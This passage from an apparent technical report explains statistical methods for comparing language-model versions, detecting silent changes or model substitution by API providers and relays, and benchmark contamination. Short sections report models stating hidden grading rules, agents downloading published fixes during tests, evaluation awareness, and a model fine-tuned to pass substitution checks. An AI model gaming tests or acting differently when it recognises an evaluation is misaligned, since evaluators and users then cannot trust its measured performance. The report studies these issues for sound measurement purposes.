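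| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

The exact calculation gives 11 points for the top row, and the 12 in Wang's table comes from rounding. Neither pairing nor averaging helps much alone, because each leaves the noise that the other removes. Testers should plan for changes larger than the thresholds, because a true change equal to the threshold will pass it only about half the time. Reaching 80 per cent power requires a change about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the bottom row.

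In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered 1,000 times, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. (In the worked example the ratio is 2.2.) Wang also compared two models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The models had started from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training, and then trained differently, and the ratio for them was about six. An unpaired analysis found no notable difference between them. A paired analysis found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant, and averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

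Repeated runs can therefore provide most of the precision gained by adding new items. In the worked example, doubling the number of shared items halves the variance, while running each existing item a second time cuts it by 42 per cent and requires no new questions. Adding items still reduces variance more per answer generated, but good items are often harder to get than answers.

A rule of thumb from the same measurements is that the paired variance of a difference, at one run per item, is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is either model's accuracy. A reader who knows only that two versions scored about 70 per cent on the same 500 items can estimate the standard error of the difference as √(0.21/500), or 2 points, and should ignore gaps of less than about 4 points. The rule underestimates the standard error for multiple-choice tests on which the models are close to guessing. All of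 Wang's suites score answers as correct or incorrect, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of scoring, such as grades for politeness.

Pairing also improves precision in very large suites. When Kübler and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B store part of its working memory with fewer digits, accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 items. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the loss was very unlikely to be due to chance. The unpaired standard error would have been about 0.44 points, too large for the same loss to be significant on a two-sided test. They also report detecting a 0.3-point loss in a larger model, but the evidence for it is weaker. They ran three tests and counted a loss if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05, and the three values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

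Averaging over runs affects what a difference between models means. Wang imagines two models, one that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another that does so 61 per cent of the time. With enough runs, the difference becomes statistically significant, even if it matters little in practice. If users took a majority vote over many answers to each question, both models would get everything right. Average accuracy suits the shop because each customer gets a single answer.

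To plan a test, a tester needs estimates of D, P and C, which can come from a pilot with several runs per item. An item's average over K runs still contains some prediction noise, so the variance of those averages is D + P/K, and the tester has to subtract P/K to estimate D. On MATH500 with five runs per item, skipping this correction made the estimate of the paired data variance wrong by about 70 per cent, even with 2,000 items, because adding items doesn't reduce the bias.

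### Sharing the random draws

Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, because each version makes its own random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose giving both versions the same draws as well as the same items. At each step, the software that picks the next token uses the same random numbers for both versions, so they pick the same token if they assign the same probabilities.

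Suppose the only possible answers on a borderline claim are "refund" and "refuse", and the old version answers "refund" with probability 0.70 and the new one with probability 0.72. If their random draws are independent, the two versions disagree 0.70 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.72 = 41 per cent of the time, almost entirely by chance. Using the same draws for both reduces disagreement to 2 per cent, always in the direction of the real change, without altering either version's own refund rate.

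When the researchers compared Llama models with one and three billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in college computer science, shared draws needed 40 per cent fewer samples to reach a given accuracy. The reduction rose to 75 per cent for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The researchers note that comparing successive versions of a model is a natural use for the method.

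Wang is more sceptical and calls fixing the random seed brittle, saying it works only on the exact same model. The experiments with similar models show that this claim is too strong, at least for short answers. In a long answer the two texts will eventually diverge, and the shared random numbers then apply to different sentences, so the gain probably shrinks. The researchers report similar results on mathematics and programming problems, but they focus mostly on single-letter answers. For those, a tester who can see the model's probabilities can use an easier method that Miller suggests, which is to score each item by the probability the model assigns to the right letter. This removes the prediction noise altogether.

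Sharing draws, like *Diff Mining*, requires token probabilities and two versions that divide text into tokens the same way. It also requires control over how the software picks tokens. Few customers have that access, so the shop has to rely on repeated runs.

### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a quicker way to remove prediction noise, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. The change may only turn the noise into variation that repeated runs can't reduce.

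If a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false suite varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, then at the normal temperature the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets an item right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance to 1/4. A single run is exactly as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

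Measurements support this. On CRUXEval, a set of code-reasoning problems, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but data noise dominated at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer in Miller's example were spread evenly from one third to 1, the model would average 67 per cent at the normal temperature and 75 per cent at zero. If a shop runs its assistant at the normal temperature, a test at zero would not measure the performance its customers get.

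### Items that never change

The coin-toss calculation used only the 22 requests on which the versions disagreed. Kübler and colleagues prove in general that removing every item on which two versions agree increases the difference in scores and its standard error by the same proportion, so the strength of the evidence doesn't change. An item that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, takes time to run but adds no information about the difference.

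They tried to identify such items in advance. Llama 3.1 8B answered the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times each at a temperature of 0.3, and it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing those questions cut the suite to just over half its size but kept 86 per cent of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89 per cent of those caused by another.

This filtering works well for compression, which mostly changes results on items the model already answered inconsistently, but it would be risky for a new release. In Cacioli's comparison of two Qwen versions, half of the changed items moved by at least nine answers in ten, so the old version had been almost perfectly consistent on them. A filter based on that consistency would have removed many of them. Regression suites are also meant to catch new failures on items the old version always gets right. Such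 items provide no information while both versions pass, but a failure by the new version is very informative.

### Variants that count for less

All the sample sizes so far assume the items are independent. Suppose the shop makes its 200 requests by writing 20 templates and filling each with ten sets of names and products. If the new version mishandles one template, it may fail all ten variants, and those ten failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

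Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group. When items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the standard error grows. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three suites.

| Suite | What the items in a group share | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 |
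| MGSM | One problem, translated into several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP is only as precise as a suite of independent items about a ninth of its size. On RACE-H, however, grouping barely reduces precision.

For groups of equal size m, a standard approximation is that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between items in a group. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the shop's 200 requests give about as much precision as 36 independent ones. Writing more templates would improve precision far more than adding variants to the existing 20.

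Miller's ratios are for the scores of single models. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the *changes* on two variants. If a template is hard for both versions, that difficulty cancels, so the penalty may be smaller. But an update that affects all the refund claims written in one style will move the scores on that template's variants together, so the tester should calculate the clustered error from the differences instead of assuming that pairing has removed the correlation.

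Repeated runs are an extreme case of the same problem. A tester who collects ten answers to each of 200 requests and enters all 2,000 into the ordinary formula will get error bars that are far too narrow. Averaging the ten answers to each request and treating each average as one score fixes this.

### Small suites

The figure of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell-shaped curve. Miller considers this good enough for suites with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue that it fails on suites with fewer than a few hundred items, which are becoming more common as testers turn to specialised and expensive tasks.

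They simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, and the shortfall was worse with fewer items. Coverage also fell short for paired comparisons and clustered items. The reason is clearest when a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which the researchers recommend instead for single scores, runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

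To estimate the difference between two versions on the same items, they recommend a Bayesian method. It initially treats all levels of accuracy as equally likely, allows for a correlation between the versions, and calculates which differences are plausible given the results. If the tester only wants to know whether the versions differ, the coin-toss test is another option, since it calculates probabilities exactly and doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation.

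Better methods give more accurate error bars, but they can't make a small suite sensitive. Five disagreements that all go the same way have a p-value of 0.0625 on a two-sided coin-toss test, so the versions have to disagree on at least six items before any result can be significant at the 5 per cent level. At the shop's rate of 22 disagreements in 200 requests, a suite of 20 would produce about two on average.

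## Detecting that a served model has changed at all

A suite of 20 refund requests will rarely prove that the shop's assistant has become stricter. Detecting whether the provider has changed anything at all is much easier, because any difference in the output counts as evidence, even one unrelated to refunds. The tester can use any prompt and doesn't need a scoring rule.

Customers have good reason to check whether a served model has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, altered system prompts also reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times.

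### Comparing two batches of answers

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service answered prompt x with text y last month, and Q(y | x) the probability that it does so today. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt in the test. A false alarm means rejecting this hypothesis when nothing has changed, and a miss means failing to reject it when something has. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) frame the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing*. They fix the false-alarm rate in advance and look for the test with the fewest misses.

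The tester can't see P and Q, only samples of answers. Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so counting identical ones is useless. Gao and colleagues instead line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Their statistic is

matches among old answers + matches among new answers − 2 × matches between old and new

where each term is an average over pairs. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the total is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much as the real ones. This is called a permutation test.

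With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against open models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that makes their text traceable). It also detected a model they had fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently affects answers about others, so a monitor may not need prompts related to the change.

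### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to its limit with a prompt that is just the letter "x". The method needs a service that returns log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints (each an address at which one provider offers one model) returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens each time.

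1. Send "x" repeatedly, asking for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities.
2. Divide the readings into two windows, one earlier and one later. If a token is missing from a reading, give it the lowest value in that reading, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each window.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
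5. Get a p-value for S from a permutation test that shuffles the readings between the two windows.

The readings need averaging because rounding and batch size make them fluctuate even when the model is the same.

Testers can detect a small change with far fewer samples if they see log probabilities rather than only text. Suppose an update raises the probability that the reply starts with "Hello" from 0.30 to 0.31. A tester who sees only the text would need about 33,000 replies from before the update and another 33,000 from after it to detect this with 80 per cent power. The log probability rises from −1.204 to −1.171. If single readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, six readings from before and six from after give the same power.

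To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning the model, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The AUC here is the probability that a method finds a bigger difference between the original and an altered copy than between two batches from the original. The two rival methods were model equality testing and a test that asked 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, much like the fixed questions in the 2023 study of GPT-4, and compared accuracy on each one.

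| Method | AUC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The cost figures are based on sending each prompt once an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A test with ten readings on each side therefore covers 20 hours.

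The difference in cost is clear, but the lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain. The 95 per cent intervals for the two methods overlap widely, at 0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944. Both methods were tested on the same altered copies, so a paired analysis might show whether the lead is real. The low score for model equality testing also depends on how the researchers ran it, sampling answers at a temperature of 1 as Gao and colleagues had done. In the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes, a version of the test run at temperature zero reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year.

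Log-probability tracking has its clearest advantage in detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1 per cent of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6 per cent and model equality testing required 50 per cent. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and adjusts a model through small added matrices. In one of the models, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

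### Monitoring without an answer key

In the laboratory tests, the researchers knew which copies they had altered. They also queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, but nobody told them when any of those models had changed.

Testing every day with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about 18 false alarms a year, and real changes are probably much rarer than that. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a far stricter rule. Every hour, they calculated S from two adjacent windows of 24 readings, and they flagged a change only if S was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented update that raised "Hello" from 0.30 to 0.31 would shift that token's log probability by 0.033, about a thirtieth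 of the threshold. The field study therefore could not detect the tiny changes that the method had caught in the laboratory.

Even so, the rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Seven of the ten providers had at least one, but none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the researchers can't say how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the rule missed.

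Another way to control false alarms is to let evidence build up over many checks. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this with e-values, which Madras and colleagues also use to control false findings in searches. Leshin and Shah's system needs only text. At each check, it sends 800 requests for a few tokens each, using a fixed set of prompts, and compares the answers with a stored baseline. In tests on a model the researchers hosted themselves, the system caught four of five kinds of change at the next check, including a new version and a quantised copy. The fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

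### Services that return only text

Most services return no log probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which a tiny change in the weights changes the output text. For these prompts, which they call border inputs, two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

With two candidate tokens, the effect of a tie is easy to calculate. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by g, and the temperature is T, the model picks the first token with probability

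p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose an update increases g by 0.02. The table gives p before and after the update.

| Gap before the update | Temperature | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 88% |

Lowering the temperature hides the update if one token has a clear lead, but magnifies it if the tokens are tied. For a small change d in the gap, the strength of the signal relative to the sampling noise, squared, is

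(d/T)² × p × (1 − p)

At a tie, p × (1 − p) is always one quarter, so the expression grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token has any lead, p × (1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal vanishes. The researchers prove the result for a vocabulary of any size.

In theory, exact ties should never happen. In practice, rounding and shifting batch sizes make some near-ties produce different outputs from run to run, so a tester can find border inputs without access to the model's internals. The researchers sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one first token. Across nine small open models, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts qualified.

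To monitor a service, they recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later sent each input three more times. After a real change, the tie between tokens usually breaks, and the model returns the same token every time. An unchanged model also returns the same token three times in a row on a quarter of evenly tied inputs by chance, so testing a single input would cause too many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about one in a thousand if they behave independently. The researchers average the change in the tokens' shares over the inputs rather than requiring all five to agree.

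On the altered copies of open models, this reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The same money bought an AUC of only 0.61 with model equality testing at temperature zero. (The $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, while the 14 cents for log-probability tracking paid for one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.)

In a field trial, the researchers checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

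The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers tried up to 2,000 prompts and found a cheap border input on 76 per cent of 131 endpoints. Reasoning models can cost more to monitor because they may write other tokens before the answer. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so outside users couldn't see the first token.

### Resellers that may substitute another model

Some customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to a model provider, often at a discount. A relay can save money by sending them to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that this substitution was widespread among the relays it examined. In one case, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

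It is better to compare a relay with the official service than with its own past. Its past is of little use here because the relay may have been serving the wrong model from the first day. *KBF* (2026) adds that relays change their suppliers and settings so often that a tester can hardly collect a stable history.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with five questions that require the model to choose an item, such as a number, letter or colour, from a short list. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and the answers they pick most often differ from model to model. The researchers ask the official service each question 1,000 times and store the counts. To test a relay, they ask it each question 50 times and compare the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, which gives one p-value per question.

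They then combine the five p-values so that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. They convert each p-value, p, to tan[π × (0.5 − p)], which is zero when p is 0.5 and about 318 when p is 0.001. If one question gives 0.001 and the others 0.5, the converted values average about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005. A simple average of the p-values would be 0.4.

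The researchers tried this on 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four they examined most closely, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct. A test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The substitutions were controlled, and the wrong model answered every request.

A relay might instead divert only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If it diverts one request in ten, the answer counts shift by only a tenth as much, and a tester needs about a hundred times as many requests to detect the shift with the same power. A tester who has stored counts for the likely substitutes can estimate the diverted share by finding the mixture of models that best fits the relay's answers. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, with half the requests diverted, the typical error was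 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and below 2 points with 500. The estimate assumes that the relay diverts test questions as often as ordinary requests.

Results from relays on the market are less clear. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the ten that matched or exceeded it. The link with price is only suggestive, because the difference has a p-value of 0.07 and the researchers did not choose the relays at random.

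They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairings of a relay and a model, and seven gained or lost a flag. They also collected new answers from the official services in each round, so they could separate changes at the relay from changes at the official service. Some of the seven may still reflect chance, but a buyer who tests a relay once learns little about how it will behave next month.

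### What an alarm leaves open

A relay can be flagged even if it hasn't swapped the model. Miao and colleagues kept four models the same and changed only settings, such as the system prompt, temperature or maximum answer length. With the mildest changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of the time, but some of the other models often failed. When the researchers asked for a particular answer style or format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1 per cent of the tests. The tests could therefore flag an honest relay that adds a harmless line to every prompt.

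Changes in hardware and software can also set off an alarm. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Nearly every check of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the same model on its developer's own service raised none. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change in how the service labelled its tokens, because the probabilities had stayed the same.

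The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's copy of one model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But these distances explained only 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems; two services can produce quite different programs of equal quality.

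Failing to detect a change doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. A test of the first token will miss a change that makes answers shorter but doesn't affect how they begin. If the test prompt is "x", it can also miss a new rule that applies only to refund requests.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first check that runs constantly and prompts a fuller investigation when it detects a change. After an alarm, the shop would rerun the 200 refund requests and, if those results looked normal, search for differences nobody had listed. It would be a mistake to treat the alarm itself as evidence of a worse assistant, because new hardware can also set it off. In that case, the shop would have run its suite once unnecessarily.

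### If the provider recognises the probes

All these methods rely on the service treating a test like any other request. Sending only "x" every hour and requesting one token in reply doesn't look like normal customer use. A provider could recognise these requests and keep returning the old answer after changing the model for everyone else. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would hurt the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

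A provider can also block such tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. Relays have a stronger motive to cheat. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work by Zhang, Li and Wang, who fine-tuned a weaker model to pass tests of this kind.

The obvious defence is to vary the probes, though how much this weakens detection depends on the method. Log-probability tracking loses little because almost any prompt works. Across 16 prompts, the shortest and longest differed by only about 1 per cent in AUC. But the tester still has to compare each prompt's results with earlier results for the same prompt, so a new prompt cannot reveal a change that happened before its first use. The tester would have to prepare a pool of prompts, record a baseline for each, and use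 them in an unpredictable order.

Border inputs are harder to replace because most prompts aren't sensitive enough. At the rates found in the nine open models, finding a new one takes between about 50 and 570 requests, plus 50 more for its baseline. That is still a small number of requests, but the tester has to send them before the model changes. Border inputs for one model are also no more likely than other prompts to work on a different model, so the tester has to search again after a major change. The fixed prompts that Leshin and colleagues use don't require this search and provide one continuous record, but a provider could learn to recognise them.

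Probes are easiest to vary when a trusted copy of the model is available. A tester who suspects a relay can write new questions and send them to the relay and the official service on the same day, without needing any earlier results. However, each new set of questions requires a new reference sample, which for the five choice questions was 20 times as large as the sample from the relay. New questions may also distinguish the models less well than ones the tester has already tried.

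The shop could use its own archive of refund requests as probes, which would be hard for a provider to single out. Model equality testing works on any prompts and needs no scoring, so the shop could mix a few old requests into its normal traffic and compare the answers with stored ones. It would pay for longer answers and miss more small changes, but any change it detected would be in how the assistant answers customers.

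## How fixed items lose their value over time

Test items for language models age as NAEP's question about acid rain did, and often faster. Developers may train on the items, deliberately or not, and may use models' scores on them to choose between candidate models.

An inflated score doesn't by itself spoil a comparison between versions. Let a(v) be the score that version v would get on fresh items of the same kind, and b(v) the number of points by which the fixed suite flatters it. The measured change is then

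s(new) − s(old) = [a(new) − a(old)] + [b(new) − b(old)]

If the suite inflates both versions' scores by nine points, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is still correct, even though each score is too high. The comparison misleads when the inflation, b, grows from one version to the next.

### A twin suite

A tester can estimate b by writing a twin, a second suite of fresh items that follows the same recipe as the first, and giving both suites to both versions. Suppose the results are these:

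| | Fixed suite | Twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| New version | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| Gain | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The new version gained ten points on the fixed suite but only three on the twin suite of new items, so seven of the ten points did not carry over.

Noise could account for some of the 7-point difference between the two gains. If each suite has 500 items and each version answers each item once, Wang's rule of thumb gives each gain a standard error of about 2 points. The difference then has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 12.5. With 200 items per suite, the interval would include zero.

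The twin could also be harder than the original. If it is two points harder for both versions, this explains the gap in the old version's row and cancels out of the 7-point difference. But a harder twin could lower the two versions' scores by different amounts. Suppose the update multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor on both suites. On the fixed suite the odds rose from 70:30 to 80:20, a factor of 1.71. Applying that factor to the old version's odds on the twin predicts a score of 78 for the new version, but it scored 71, so a twin that is slightly harder throughout is a poor explanation. A better one would be that the update helped with only one kind of item and the twin happened to contain fewer items of that kind.

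A tester can check for this by grouping the items of both suites by type and by how often the old version solves them, then comparing the gains within each group. Another check uses models whose training ended before the fixed suite appeared. These models can't have been trained on either suite, so any gap in their scores must come from difficulty or chance. The best precaution is to write all the items together, publish a randomly chosen half and hold back the rest, so that the halves differ only by chance.

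Even a clean result does not identify the cause of the gap. The new version's training data may have included the items, or its developer may have tuned it to that style of question. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could produce the same gap if the new version recognises the old items as tests more often.

### Items that reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on web text, which includes test questions that people have posted. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of training text for items from well-known suites. In one collection with text up to 2022, it found 27.7 per cent of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 32.6 per cent of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The share for ARC-Challenge was 17 times the share in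 a collection from 2020. A model version trained on later text will therefore often have more of a suite in its training data than its predecessor had, although a single web crawl from January 2025 contained fewer of the items than the 2022 collection did.

Finding an item in a training collection doesn't show that a model learned it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of learning in the output of four base models (models that have had only pre-training). They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble" from one original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base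 reproduced 9.1 per cent.

The researchers then rescored the models on 20 suites, marking as wrong every item a model had reproduced. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This penalty is too harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.7 per cent, which can't be a fair estimate of its ability to write short programs. ERNIE's real standing lies somewhere between the two averages.

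These four models came from different developers. The same paper's comparison of Kimi K3 with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more useful for version testing. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the successor is built on the same model but has had further training. Any new leak therefore probably entered after pre-training. Qin and colleagues ran both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a suite of tasks for agents that use a computer's command line. Hidden tests grade the work, and the instructions leave out some of the rules these tests enforce.

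K3 stated such an unmentioned rule while solving one of 63 tasks, and K3.1 Pro did so on nine. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions on 66 tasks, K3 stated such a rule on six and K3.1 Pro on 34. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test allows for all four voices. On another, which asks for a measurement of radioactivity in food, it considered a further correction, wrongly decided that its instructions forbade it, and submitted a figure that the hidden test accepts.

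Chance is unlikely to explain a split of nine to one. Even if the versions had no such task in common, ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time. But a language model did the counting, and a model might infer some rules from general knowledge, since harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges. The counts also don't show how many of the nine tasks K3.1 Pro would have failed without the extra rule. They are good evidence that b grew between these versions, but they don't show by how much.

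A new version can also find the answers during the test. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the tasks in *SWE Atlas*, its suite for coding agents, because newer models had begun to download the published fixes. The tasks had always allowed this, but an older version that never looked for the fixes gained nothing, so only the newer ones benefited.

### Tuning, selection and selective reporting

Developers can fit a model to a suite without training on its items, by writing practice tasks in the same style, matching the expected answer format, or guessing what the scorer rewards. To look for this, Lo and Lo built MaxxBench from 89 tasks in DeepSWE, a suite of long programming tasks. They changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lower-case file names. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 per cent on the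 original tasks to 68.0 per cent on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent.

DeepSWE had seemed well protected. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to public projects. But the drops don't prove that anyone tuned for it. The modified tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison lacks a model that nobody could have tuned for DeepSWE. The two models' scores also fell by similar amounts, so Kimi kept most of its lead, which was 8.0 points on the original tasks and 5.5 on the modified ones. With 89 tasks, noise alone could easily produce that 2.5-point change.

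Tuning can also teach a model something useful. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model trained by trial and error on coding tasks solved problems it had previously failed in three other suites. On DeepSWE, its median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. By contrast, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising for one coding suite brought limited gains on others. How much carries over seems to depend on the training and the suites, and has to be measured with a twin or a second suite.

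Selection inflates scores even when no candidate has been tuned. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that would all average 80 per cent on the item population, and releases the one that does best on a suite of 500 items. By Wang's rule, the difference between two candidates has a standard error of √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, so each candidate's own luck has a standard deviation of 1.8/√2, or about 1.3 points. The luckiest of 20 typically lies 1.87 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, above the average. If the developer chose the old version the same way, both scores are inflated by the same amount and the comparison is unaffected. If the old version was the only candidate, the new one will appear 2.4 points better even though the two are equally good.

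A developer can also benefit from the same luck by reporting selectively. It can run a model under many settings, or try many variants, and announce only the highest score, while customers get a different setting or variant. Outsiders can seldom tell how many attempts the developer made. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish scores for coding agents but disclose very little about the harness, the prompts or the sampling. If a developer reports the best of 5 for one version and the best of 50 for the next, this adds about 1.4 points to the apparent gain in the example above.

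A customer who reruns the released model on the same suite removes the part of the bonus that came from lucky runs. The rest will return on every rerun because the model happens to suit those 500 items, so removing it requires fresh items.

The shop faces a small version of this problem. If the staff rewrite the assistant's prompt after each failure until nearly all 200 old requests pass, they have fitted the prompt to those requests. They should try the final wording on requests they did not use while writing it.

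### When nearly every item is solved

A suite is saturated when models solve nearly all its items, so that it no longer separates versions. Saturation usually makes real improvement undetectable rather than producing false signs of improvement. Suppose the old version fails 4 of 200 items. A perfect new version would differ from it on only those four items, but the coin-toss test needs at least six disagreements to detect a change, so it could not detect any improvement. The same suite can still reveal damage, because the new version could fail any of the 196 items the old one solved.

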